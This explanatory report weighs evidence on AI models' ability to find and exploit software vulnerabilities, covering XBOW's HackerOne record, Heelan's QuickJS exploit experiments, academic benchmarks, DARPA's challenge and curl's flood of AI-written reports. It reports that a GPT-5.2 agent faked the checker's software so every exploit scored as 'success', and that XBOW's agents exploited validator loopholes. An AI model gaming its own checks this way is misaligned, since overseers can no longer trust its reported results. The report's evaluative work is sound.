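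Still, XBOW's record is much better evidence of reliability than a single find. Its reports covered many websites that it did not build, and outsiders with no reason to favor it accepted hundreds of those reports. But the figures leave out every website where the system searched and found nothing, so we can't use them to calculate its success rate per website.

XBOW's reports also provide little evidence about OpenAI's ratings. Ziegler writes that from June 2024 the best models for XBOW's work came from Anthropic, and later from Google as well. By the summer of 2025, XBOW's main agents ran on a mix of both companies' models. XBOW did not say which model produced which report.

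### What the ranking measures

HackerOne ranks people and firms by reputation, a running total of points. Under HackerOne's *Reputation*, a report earns 7 points when a company accepts it, and a bounty adds between 10 and 50 more, depending on how the payment compares with the company's average. A report marked informative earns nothing, and one marked not applicable loses 5 points unless the sender closes it first. XBOW closed most of its not-applicable reports itself, so it lost few points for them.

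These rules reward volume. Finding 100 flaws that each earn the smallest bounty bonus brings 1,700 points, compared with 1,140 for finding 20 that each earn the largest. An automated system can test sites day and night, and wrong reports do it little harm as long as most of its other reports are valid.

HackerOne measures severity with a separate score called "Impact", which *Signal and Impact* defines as the average number of points per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50. CyberScoop reported that XBOW had a "reputation score" of around 17. This must be its Impact, since a firm with hundreds of accepted reports has far more than 17 reputation points. A medium bounty earns 15 points and a high one 25, so XBOW's average paid find was a little above medium severity. Prins told CyberScoop that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in their impact on a business.

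### Critics and replies

The security practitioner Amélie Koran told CyberScoop that XBOW's findings were mostly "surface material". Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws AI tools find vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and confirm. XBOW's method favors such flaws because its system reports only what a validator can confirm.

The most detailed criticism comes from a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field. *Milestone announcements by young AI applications startups* (2026) notes that XBOW led in reputation but not in earnings. It had made less than $40,000 in bounties since opening its account in February 2024, well below what professional bug hunters earn. A friend of the writer also filtered the leaderboard and found that about 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting.

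That last figure is second-hand, and outsiders can't check it because most of the reports are private. XBOW's other work was more varied. Dolan-Gavitt says it attacked open-source programs from Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software, and reported 174 vulnerabilities to their maintainers. About half were cross-site scripting, and others let attackers read private files or run code on the server.

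The essay also argues that if XBOW had really automated bug hunting, AI firms would have taken over the leaderboards by 2026, but mostly the same freelancers still led them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then XBOW had stopped competing for rank and HackerOne had begun to list individuals separately from firms.

In the online discussion *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, a user called hinterlands argued that first place did not make XBOW the best bug hunter in the country, because many bounty programmes pay little and do not attract the best researchers. But hinterlands also thought that a tool that finds easy flaws cheaply would be very useful, as few experts want that work. Another user, jamessinghal, noted that XBOW's results varied greatly between companies, with 22 of 24 closed reports valid at Walt Disney but only 3 of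 43 at AT&T. Others replied that AT&T excluded many more kinds of flaw. An average acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on which companies a firm chooses to test.

De Moor rejected the claim that XBOW found only simple flaws, and he promised more complex examples. The company had already named one, a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product that affected more than 2,000 machines. He agreed that the bounties did not cover the cost of running the system. XBOW's record shows that an automated system could find many real flaws, but not that it did so more cheaply than people.

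### Other systems on the leaderboard

On 5 August 2025 HackerOne began to distinguish individual researchers from what its *Hacking in the Age of AI* calls "AI-powered collectives". Prins told CyberScoop that comparing XBOW with one person was unfair because XBOW was a company with several people and venture funding. HackerOne later reported that autonomous agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports in 2025. XBOW probably submitted most of them.

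The security firm FireCompass (2026) later ran its own agents on HackerOne, spending about $5,000 a month on computing. It filed 150 reports in the second quarter of 2026. Companies accepted 19, marked 58 as duplicates and 49 as informative, rejected 6 as not applicable, and had not decided on the other 18. The 19 accepted reports were enough for third place on a filtered US leaderboard for businesses testing web applications.

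FireCompass blames its many duplicates on slow human review. It paid for one shift of reviewers a day, and competitors reported the same flaws while its finished reports waited. This is plausible, but there may also be duplicates because several firms running similar models find the same easy flaws. Computing cost about $790 per accepted report, excluding the reviewers' wages.

Joseph Thacker and a friend who works full-time as a cardiologist built a similar system around Anthropic's Claude. In *We built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) counts 126 findings in the first half of 2026, of which 77 were accepted or still under review, 35 were duplicates, and 14 were informative or not applicable. Thacker counts the first two groups as real, or 89% of the findings, which assumes that those still under review are valid.

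About 80% of what the system first flagged was false, and a second AI agent assigned to disprove each finding lowered this only to about 60%. Thacker and his friend must have discarded many false findings before they submitted anything. Other firms may do the same, so a high acceptance rate can reflect careful sorting more than an accurate model.

### Replacing the model with GPT-5

A firm's field record reflects the combined work of its model, scaffold and staff. XBOW came closer to separating them in August 2025, when it put GPT-5 into its existing system and compared the results with those of its previous set-up. OpenAI had just rated GPT-5 below High for cyber capability.

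XBOW's previous agents used an "alloy" of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. At each step, the system picked one of the two models at random and showed it the conversation so far, as though it had written all the earlier replies. One model could therefore supply an idea the other had missed.

De Moor and Ziegler report these results:

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
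| Success on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| Share of the other agent's finds that it found in one run | 23% | 70% |
| False positives among file-read findings | 18% | None |
| Live targets breached in the same time | Baseline | Nearly twice as many |

XBOW had packaged the benchmark's tasks like capture-the-flag challenges, and many came from real open-source programs. With GPT-5, the agent solved 79% of tasks in one attempt, more than the combined 68.8% that alloyed Sonnet and Gemini agents solved in two attempts in Ziegler's earlier tests. This comparison assumes that XBOW did not change the benchmark in the meantime.

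In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of a set of vulnerabilities that the old agent had found. The old agent, also in a single run, found only 23% of a set that the GPT-5 agent had found. Two equally good agents would be expected to score about the same, so the gap favours the GPT-5 agent.

But neither number shows how many flaws each agent found in total. XBOW normally attacks a target several times, and the old agent might also have missed some of its own 100 flaws if it had been run once more. XBOW doesn't publish how many it would have found again, which would show how much of the 30% that GPT-5 missed was due to chance. It also doesn't say exactly how it collected the two lists. If each came from one run on the same websites, the percentages would imply that GPT-5 found about three times as many flaws as the old agent, while XBOW's other results suggest about twice as many.

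The median number of steps is weaker evidence, because GPT-5 did more in each step. De Moor and Ziegler noticed that it wrote long sequences of commands to explore a site and act on what it found in a single step. A limit of 80 steps favours a model that works this way. Ziegler later acknowledged the problem in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026) and also compared models by the amount of text they produced.

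XBOW reported no false positives in the file-read tests, which is encouraging, but it does not say how many findings there were. If there were 30, an underlying error rate of almost 10% could still have produced no false positives. For cross-site scripting, GPT-5 sometimes produced false exploits that the validator accepted.

XBOW's most realistic test used live targets. At the Black Hat conference, it had demonstrated its system on websites listed on HackerOne. A week later it repeated the run with GPT-5 and breached nearly twice as many different targets in the same time. XBOW seems to have run each set-up only once, so luck or changes to the websites may have affected the result. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the benchmark also shows a large improvement.

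### XBOW and OpenAI's assessment

De Moor and Ziegler write that they are "not disputing" OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5. OpenAI tested whether the model could do certain tasks unaided, and De Moor and Ziegler argue that a platform, as well as a person, can provide the aid a model needs. OpenAI had itself warned that better scaffolds could raise the model's results considerably.

XBOW's scaffold alone does not seem to explain GPT-5's good results, because XBOW had also tried o3 in its system and "didn't get much joy" out of it. The two models scored about the same on OpenAI's puzzles, so OpenAI's tests seem to have missed a real difference between them. XBOW published no scores for o3, so the size of that difference is unknown.

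De Moor and Ziegler suggest one explanation. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were worse than other models at searching websites. An agent using one such model, DeepSeek R1, once reasoned for many minutes before sending a single request. It concluded that a flaw existed and wrote an elaborate exploit in which every address was wrong. GPT-5 was better at combining reasoning with exploration. This skill may matter less in a puzzle with a fixed solution than on a large, unfamiliar website.

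The scaffold matters too. Two attempts with Sonnet alone solved 57.5% of Ziegler's tasks, and two with Gemini alone solved 46.4%. A simple change to the scaffold, mixing the two models within each attempt, raised the two-attempt success rate to 68.8%, 11 percentage points above Sonnet alone. The models and the step limit per attempt stayed the same.

XBOW sells the platform, so it benefits commercially from reporting that GPT-5 gets strong results inside its system and modest ones outside it. The company also designed the benchmark, ran the tests and chose which figures to publish. An independent repeat of the comparison would therefore be useful, though the improvement is large and consistent enough to be hard to dismiss.

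### GPT-5.5

In April 2026 XBOW compared GPT-5 with its successor, GPT-5.5, by miss rate, the share of known vulnerabilities that an agent failed to find (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5*). GPT-5 missed 40%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5 had failed only 21% of the tasks in August 2025, so XBOW had presumably moved to a harder benchmark, and the two sets of results are not comparable.

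XBOW ran each agent both with and without the website's source code. GPT-5.5 did better without the code than GPT-5 did with it, which matters because outside attackers usually can't see the code. When XBOW thought an agent should give up on an approach, GPT-5.5 carried on too long half as often as earlier GPT models did.

XBOW had early access to both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so it was not an ordinary outside user in these tests. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, which would give it about the same miss rate as GPT-5.5 if the benchmark was the same. When Ziegler compared models by estimated running cost, Mythos Preview was not the best choice, because a cheaper model could make more attempts for the same money.

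By August 2026 this had become true of much cheaper models. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), Ziegler told CyberScoop that an open model would have got lost in a long task six months earlier. He said users could now run one for longer and outperform a more expensive model.

GPT-5.5's miss rate of 10% covers only flaws that someone had already discovered, because XBOW builds the benchmark from known flaws, including some from its own earlier searches. The model may find fewer than 90% of all the flaws in a website, since undiscovered ones may well be harder to find and its training data might have included descriptions of some of the known ones.

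### What outside tests add

The security consultancy Doyensec ran one of the few outside tests of XBOW's system. In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer compared it with a rival product from Aikido and checked every finding by hand. Aikido paid for the study. Both products tested the same two open-source applications, a feedback tool and a photo gallery. Frelas reports in *Aikido vs XBOW* that Aikido's product found 49 real vulnerabilities and XBOW's found 31. False positives made up 4% of Aikido's reports and 3% of XBOW's.

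The low false-positive rate supports XBOW's claims about its validators, but one system can still miss many vulnerabilities. The two products found 73 different vulnerabilities between them, of which XBOW's found 42% and both found only 7. XBOW's product missed the others partly because it could not test a site as several users at once, which is often necessary to find mistakes in access rules. Aikido's product also read the source code before it began. The study covered only two applications and a rival paid for it, so the small overlap in the products' findings is more informative than their ranking.

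Doyensec's study compares finished products, so it does not repeat XBOW's test of GPT-5 against other models. To replicate that test independently, researchers would need to run several models in the same scaffold, many times each, on the same websites and publish the failures. A fair test would also need websites whose flaws were absent from the models' training data and unknown to the people who built the scaffold.

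Testing the scaffold without the model would also help. For example, a conventional scanner that tries standard attacks could replace the model, with XBOW's target selection and validators kept in place. If the scanner found most of the same cross-site scripting flaws, AI would explain little of the leaderboard record. XBOW's poor results with o3 and DeepSeek R1 suggest that its scaffold needs a suitable model, but the company has not published a test of the scaffold without one.

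The opposite test, a model without a platform, is easier to run. Escape, which also sells security tests, included a lone model alongside commercial products in its *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark*. On an application that Escape had built with deliberate flaws, the model began looking for published solutions instead of attacking the application. A scaffold can prevent this by cutting off web access, which would improve the evidence even if it didn't make the model more skilled.

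## Controlled experiments on real software

In an experiment, the researcher decides beforehand which software to test, how many attempts each model gets and what counts as success. The results therefore include failures, which people who publish case reports mostly leave out. Several groups outside the AI companies have tested released models on real software this way.

### Writing exploits for QuickJS

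Heelan's search of the Linux kernel with o3 had not extended to writing an exploit. In January 2026 he published an experiment on exploit writing in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. An agent he had built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a previously unknown use-after-free flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. He then gave agents a report of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and asked them to write a working exploit. Some agents used Opus 4.5 and others used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had rated below High the month before.

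Nobody had published an exploit for this flaw, so the models had none to recall. According to Heelan's code repository, *Anamnesis*, his instructions explained the task and the tools but not QuickJS's internals or exploitation methods. The agents read the source code, ran QuickJS in a debugger and tried again when something failed.

Heelan varied the protections and the agent's goal. Every version randomised the program's memory layout and stopped the computer from running data as code. The harder versions restricted where the program could jump next, or put it in a sandbox that prevented it from launching other programs. In some versions the agent had to open a command shell, and in others write a file or connect to an attacker's server. Heelan counts six scenarios, although his repository lists seven set-ups.

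Each model normally got ten runs per set-up, each limited to 30 million tokens. An automatic check tested whether the exploit had done something that QuickJS cannot normally do. To test for a shell, for example, the check sent a command that would connect to a program waiting on the same machine. QuickJS cannot make such a connection itself, so any connection meant that the exploit had opened a shell.

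The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario, and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. Opus 4.5 failed all ten runs of one scenario, in which the exploit had to work out every memory address itself. Heelan never ran Opus 4.5 on the other, which was the hardest, because he thought GPT-5.2 had a better chance.

For the hardest scenario, Heelan combined all the protections and removed QuickJS's file-handling functions. He then asked GPT-5.2 to write a file, with a limit of 60 million tokens. One agent succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens, which cost about $50. He was running four agents in parallel, so the total cost was closer to $150. The agents solved most of the other scenarios in less than an hour, and a full run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

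The experiment is weaker evidence of how often the models succeed. In three of the harder set-ups, Heelan stopped as soon as one of a model's agents succeeded. He also warns that ten runs are too few to rank the two models. A model that succeeds one time in four would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so Opus 4.5 may have been able to solve the scenario it failed.

GPT-5.2 also tried to cheat. In one scenario, the checker asked Opus 4.5 whether the exploit contained any fixed addresses. A GPT-5.2 agent installed a fake version of the software the checker used to contact Opus 4.5, so that the answer would always be "success". XBOW's agents had found similar loopholes in its validators.

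heise online's *AI and Security* praises the study because Heelan published his prompts, tools and results, which most reports of AI hacking do not include. It goes on to argue that attackers could now afford working exploits for almost every device connected to the internet. That may turn out to be true, but it doesn't follow from an experiment on one flaw in one small program.

Heelan gives two caveats. The first is that QuickJS is far simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, which have at least ten times as much code. Anthropic's work on Firefox suggests this difference matters a great deal, since even the newer Opus 4.6 rarely produced an exploit there.

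The second caveat is that the agents got around protections through gaps that human exploit writers already know about, rather than finding new ones. They did combine these gaps in new ways, and Heelan had never seen GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario before. This caveat matters less for judging the danger because, as Heelan points out, human attackers do not usually invent a new way around a protection for each exploit either.

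### Offline search and live intrusion

Heelan concluded that parts of hacking will soon be limited by how many tokens a group can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. This requires tasks where an agent can search for a solution without human help and can check quickly and accurately whether it has found one. Exploit writing meets both conditions. The attacker can also do it offline, so an agent can crash its own copy of a program a thousand times and use only the working exploit on the victim.

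Much of a break-in has to happen on the victim's network, where defenders may be watching and one mistake can expose the whole operation. If each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts offline has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the first failure on the victim's network gets the attacker thrown out, the chance stays at 5%, and using more tokens doesn't raise it.

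Heelan therefore thinks his experiment is weak evidence about live intrusion. He suggests an early sign of progress there would be AI automating the work of engineers who keep companies' online services running. These engineers also work on live systems, where one mistake, such as deleting the main database, can be disastrous. He knew of no company that had fully automated this work. He argues that if general-purpose models could do it, they could probably do many of an intruder's tasks too.

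The two kinds of task roughly match the two clauses in OpenAI's definition of High. Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is mostly offline work, while an end-to-end attack also includes live work.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. They asked each professional to spend at least ten hours on it, then gave AI agents the same task. Some of the agents ran in ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding. The researchers scored each valid flaw by its severity and by how hard it was to find and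 exploit.

| Tester | Reports | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals (range) | 3 to 13 | 75% to 100% | 25.4 to 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with Claude Sonnet 4 and a mix of supervising models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

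The better version of ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and beat nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version found six and beat five of them. Running the two versions for 16 hours cost $944 and $291, but the researchers scored only the first ten hours. For those ten hours, each valid flaw cost about $66 and $30, compared with about $290 for the professionals. The ARTEMIS figures exclude the cost of the staff who watched the agents and checked their reports.

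On a real network, GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, an older and simpler scaffold. The researchers ran each agent on the network only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On Cybench, however, a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers put down to chance. A CTF test can therefore miss most of what a better scaffold adds on a real network. OpenAI had relied partly on CTF challenges when it rated GPT-5.

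Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports. ARTEMIS submitted several, and some of its mistakes would have been obvious to a person. For instance, it reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server's reply contained a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen, and missed a way to take over a Windows machine that 80% of the professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page.

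Lin and colleagues also tested whether the GPT-5 version could find four flaws that people had found and it had missed. They gave it five levels of hints, with one attempt per flaw at each level. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, and one when told only which machine to examine. It found each flaw at least once. They conclude that its main weakness was noticing where a flaw might be, and that it could usually do the technical work once it had noticed. Twenty attempts are not many, but o3 had the same weakness in Heelan's tests, where it found the Kerberos flaw far more often when he gave it less code to search.

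This was still not a live intrusion in Heelan's sense. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The agents therefore didn't need to avoid detection, and the study doesn't show whether they could have.

### Searching hundreds of projects

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these searches for unknown flaws as part of *CyberGym*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. They had agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 open-source projects without hints. An agent had to produce an input that crashed the program, and a checking tool had to confirm that the crash came from a memory error or similar fault.

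GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which the researchers traced to 7 zero-days. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes and found 22 zero-days. Both models found four of the same zero-days, so together they found 25. Several crashes can come from one flaw, so the remaining crashes were not necessarily false alarms. All the projects take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes them continuously, so the agents found flaws that years of fuzzing had missed.

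The projects contained 1,748 programs, so GPT-5 found roughly one new flaw for every 80 programs it searched. A case report about any one of the 22 flaws would have made GPT-5 look far more reliable. The whole study used more than $40,000 in API credits, but the researchers do not say how much of that they spent on the search.

In CyberGym's main test, agents have to trigger 1,507 known flaws, given a short description of each. Scores depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 succeeded in 7.7% of cases with minimal reasoning and in 22.0% when it reasoned at length. GPT-4.1 succeeded in about 9% with the description and 3.5% without it. Four scaffolds running GPT-4.1 had similar success rates but triggered different flaws, and together they triggered almost twice as many as the best one alone.

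The researchers also checked whether the models were recalling flaws from their training data. GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, did equally well on flaws published before and after its training ended. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7% on earlier flaws to 5.6% on later ones, but the drop could be chance because there were only 142 later flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a later, harder version with 920 flaws, in which an agent must find, trigger and repair each flaw.

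### Finding and exploiting paid bounties

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Berkeley rebuilt 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. One flaw, in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let any user delete another user's project. The researchers tested eight agents on finding the flaws and, separately, on exploiting them, with up to three attempts at each task.

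OpenAI's o3, running in the company's programming tool Codex, found the most flaws, 5 out of 40 (12.5%). Those five had earned $3,720 in bounties, and the search cost about $123. In the researchers' simpler scaffold, o3 found none, and the search cost $368. OpenAI had given o3 a cyber rating below High the month before.

The agents did much better at exploitation, because they received the full bounty report. o3, running in Codex, exploited 47.5% of the flaws, and the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited 67.5%. When the researchers told the eight agents only the general type of weakness, the total value of the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

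These scores may be too low. o3 in Codex refused about 14% of the time, whereas OpenAI bases its ratings on a version that almost never refuses. The automatic check also counted only the 40 listed flaws and obvious damage to the system, so an agent that found another real flaw could fail the task. For the same reason, the study gives no false-positive rate.

Anthropic tested whether GPT-5 could make a profit by finding flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. GPT-5 found two previously unknown flaws and wrote exploits that would have earned $3,694, while its API use cost $3,476. The $218 profit is small, but it would grow if models became cheaper or better.

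### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Team Atlanta had found its SQLite flaw in an earlier round of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in C and Java programs without human help. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted most of the 63 flaws so that the models could not recall them from their training data.

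Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*. Some of them had built Team Atlanta's winning system, but they also had access to the organisers' records and the other teams' code. Most usefully, they ran ordinary fuzzing, without any language model, on the same 63 flaws. It found 34 of them, made up of 30 of the 40 in C and only 4 of the 23 in Java, where programs often reject random inputs before those inputs reach the flawed code.

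The teams' systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Three teams that added little except language models to basic fuzzing also found flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, so much of the improvement came from the models. But for 15 of the 22, the organisers had shown the systems a recent code change and asked them to look for flaws in it. Reading a few hundred changed lines is much easier than searching a whole program.

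The systems also found 25 real zero-days in ten projects and repaired 12 of them. For most teams, more than 80% of the inputs they submitted as proof of a flaw were valid, and the lowest team's share was about 62%. Repairs were less reliable. When the researchers had two simpler AI tools fix the 63 flaws, between 38% and 46% of the patches passed every automatic test but proved wrong when experts read them. Some only hid the crash, and others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open.

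The final ranking is weak evidence of what the models could do. Several systems broke down partway through, two of them probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The researchers estimate that a system using only standard fuzzing and a simple patching tool would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. The teams also mixed models from several companies, so their results can't be compared with a single model's rating.

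### Giving other models the code from Mythos's finds

Several outside testers gave older or smaller models the code containing two flaws that Mythos Preview had found, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. If those models could find the flaws too, the ability had existed before Mythos and nobody had elicited it.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort picked out the functions that contained the flaws and added some background about the FreeBSD one. All eight of the small or cheap models he tested found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied much more on the OpenBSD flaw, which requires careful reasoning about how large numbers overflow. One model explained it completely, another came close, and a third described the code as robust.

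A reader then pointed out that one of these models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the maintainers had fixed it. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the old code and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. Models that called every function vulnerable would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the old code. Only one of the six gave the right answer every time.

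Isolating the function also removes most of the search. In an online discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the remaining task to telling a needle from a single straw. Semgrep measured the difference by running each model eight times on the whole file and eight times on the function alone. Given the whole OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time. Given only the function, it identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time, but all three only once.

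Other testers had more success with whole files. Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs when told which file to scan. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in Vidoc's tests on the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

Fort, in *System Over Model*, used a more elaborate scaffold but did not tell the models which function to examine. A model first writes a briefing on each file, then searches the file for common types of flaw, and finally reviews its own findings several times. The results for the FreeBSD flaw were:

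| Tester and method | Code given | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, simple request | Whole file | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, simple request | Function only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Vidoc | Whole file | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Fort, briefing and repeated review | Whole file | 3 of 3 | Not tested |

The testers judged success in different ways. Semgrep, for example, scored Opus 4.6 at 0 of 8, although the model gave the right function as its second answer in seven of those runs. Three runs is also a very small sample. Even so, GPT-5.4 failed six of eight runs with a simple request and none in the other two set-ups, which suggests that the model had the ability but the simple request did not bring it out.

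Fort then ran the scaffold on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after its own review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with help from coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. All this work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests of other models, cost less than $100 in API fees.

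Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were false. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the same scaffold with two small open models on about 50 FreeBSD files. The scaffold found the flaw but also approved so many false positives that the real finding was easy to miss. Heelan had the same problem with o3's reports in 2025. Cheap models can evidently recognise some serious flaws, but someone still has to separate them from the false positives.

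None of these tests required a working exploit. Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several made plausible suggestions, but he did not try them out. His first test supports only the conclusion that other models could recognise the same flaws once someone had found the right code. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated* notes that sceptics widely cited the test as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a scaffold, so it benefits if people believe the scaffold matters more than the model. Semgrep, which sells tools for narrowing down code before a model reads it, has a similar interest in its own result.

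### How the experiments fit the case reports

On BountyBench, o3 found only 5 of 40 known flaws, yet it found a new one in the heavily examined Linux kernel. The number of attempts helps explain this, since BountyBench allowed three and Heelan gave o3 a hundred. With three attempts, o3's success rates of 8% and 1% on the Kerberos flaw would give it a 22% or a 3% chance of finding that flaw, and its BountyBench score of 12.5% lies between them. The flaws and scaffolds were different, so the match is partly luck.

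Studies disagree about whether finding or exploiting flaws is harder. In Anthropic's work on Firefox, Opus 4.6 found flaws easily but hardly ever exploited them. In BountyBench, every agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. One reason is that BountyBench's agents received a full report, often with the steps needed to reproduce the flaw. Another is the type of flaw. Once an attacker knows that Lunary does not check who owns a project, deleting someone else's takes only a couple of requests, whereas exploiting a memory flaw in a browser takes far more work.

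QuickJS falls between these two cases because it has a memory flaw and modern protections but is a much smaller program. The earlier case reports contained no exploit of this kind by a model rated below High. GPT-5.2, which was rated below High, could write such exploits for QuickJS when someone gave it a flaw, a reliable way to check its work and enough tokens.

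## What maintainers' records show about false reports

The experiments recorded failures only from a few researchers with carefully built set-ups. Maintainers of popular software also receive reports from anyone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a form, so they see what AI tools produce for ordinary users. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have published an unusually full record. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions.

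### From one real report in six to one in twenty

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. By October 2024 it had received 477 and confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4%, according to Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*. Most reports were therefore wrong, or described something harmless, even before AI tools became common.

In 2025 the curl project received far more AI-written reports that were plainly wrong or worthless, which maintainers call AI slop. A May 2025 report claimed a new exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol, and included a proof of concept and debugger output. Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the function named in the report did not exist and the debugger session was made up. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

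He gave yearly counts in his weekly email of 28 November 2025 and the final total for 2025 in the email of 2 January 2026:

| Period | Reports | Obvious AI slop | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2024 | 477 | Not given | 15.4% |
| 2024 | 86 | 6 | Almost 13% |
| 2025, to 28 November | 140 | 28 | Below 6% |
| 2025, whole year | 181 | Not given | Not given |

These shares amount to about 11 real vulnerabilities in 2024 and about 8 in the first eleven months of 2025, so the increase in reports did not lead to more confirmed flaws. Obvious slop explains only part of the decline in the confirmed share, which still fell from roughly 14% to 7% when those reports are excluded. Stenberg suspected that many of the other reporters had also relied on AI and hidden it better. In his post on ending the bounty, he also wondered whether researchers had already found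 the easy flaws in the programme's first five years. That seems less likely now, because the confirmed share recovered in 2026.

His estimates of the share of reports that are slop vary. The November figures put it at 20%, which he called conservative. In the slides for his February 2026 talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, he put it at 30 to 70% and said the exact rate was hard to assess. The share of confirmed reports is more reliable, because curl's security team decides each case and doesn't need to guess who wrote the report.

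### Good findings in the same months

On 11 August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability in curl. Stenberg describes it, in a post on a "new breed of analyzers", as the first accurate report to curl that seemed to involve AI. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with a commercial AI tool called ZeroPath. Stanislav Fort of AISLE sent others.

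Some of these findings required knowledge of how a protocol should work. For example, the tool found that curl's code for TFTP, an old method of transferring files, did not check whether each packet came from the server that had answered first, so someone else on the network could insert false data. Conventional tools had missed such problems, partly because they can only analyse code that someone has built for a particular system, while the AI tools read all the code.

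Stenberg wrote in an email on 17 October 2025 that the curl team had worked through 809 suspected problems from the two tools and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. This is close to the 15.4% from the bounty, but the 15% includes bugs of every kind, and few of them were vulnerabilities. Many of the rejected items were accurate but too minor to fix.

Curl continued to receive both slop and good reports. In the email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg counted six new reports on HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's bounty. Two were clearly slop and one was real. AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. A week later, he reported twelve more HackerOne submissions, none confirmed, while good reports were arriving by email.

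### Ending the bounty

curl's bounty had offered between $500 and $10,000 per vulnerability, and Stenberg thought the money explained why so many reporters labelled their finding critical. He had tried gentler measures first. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

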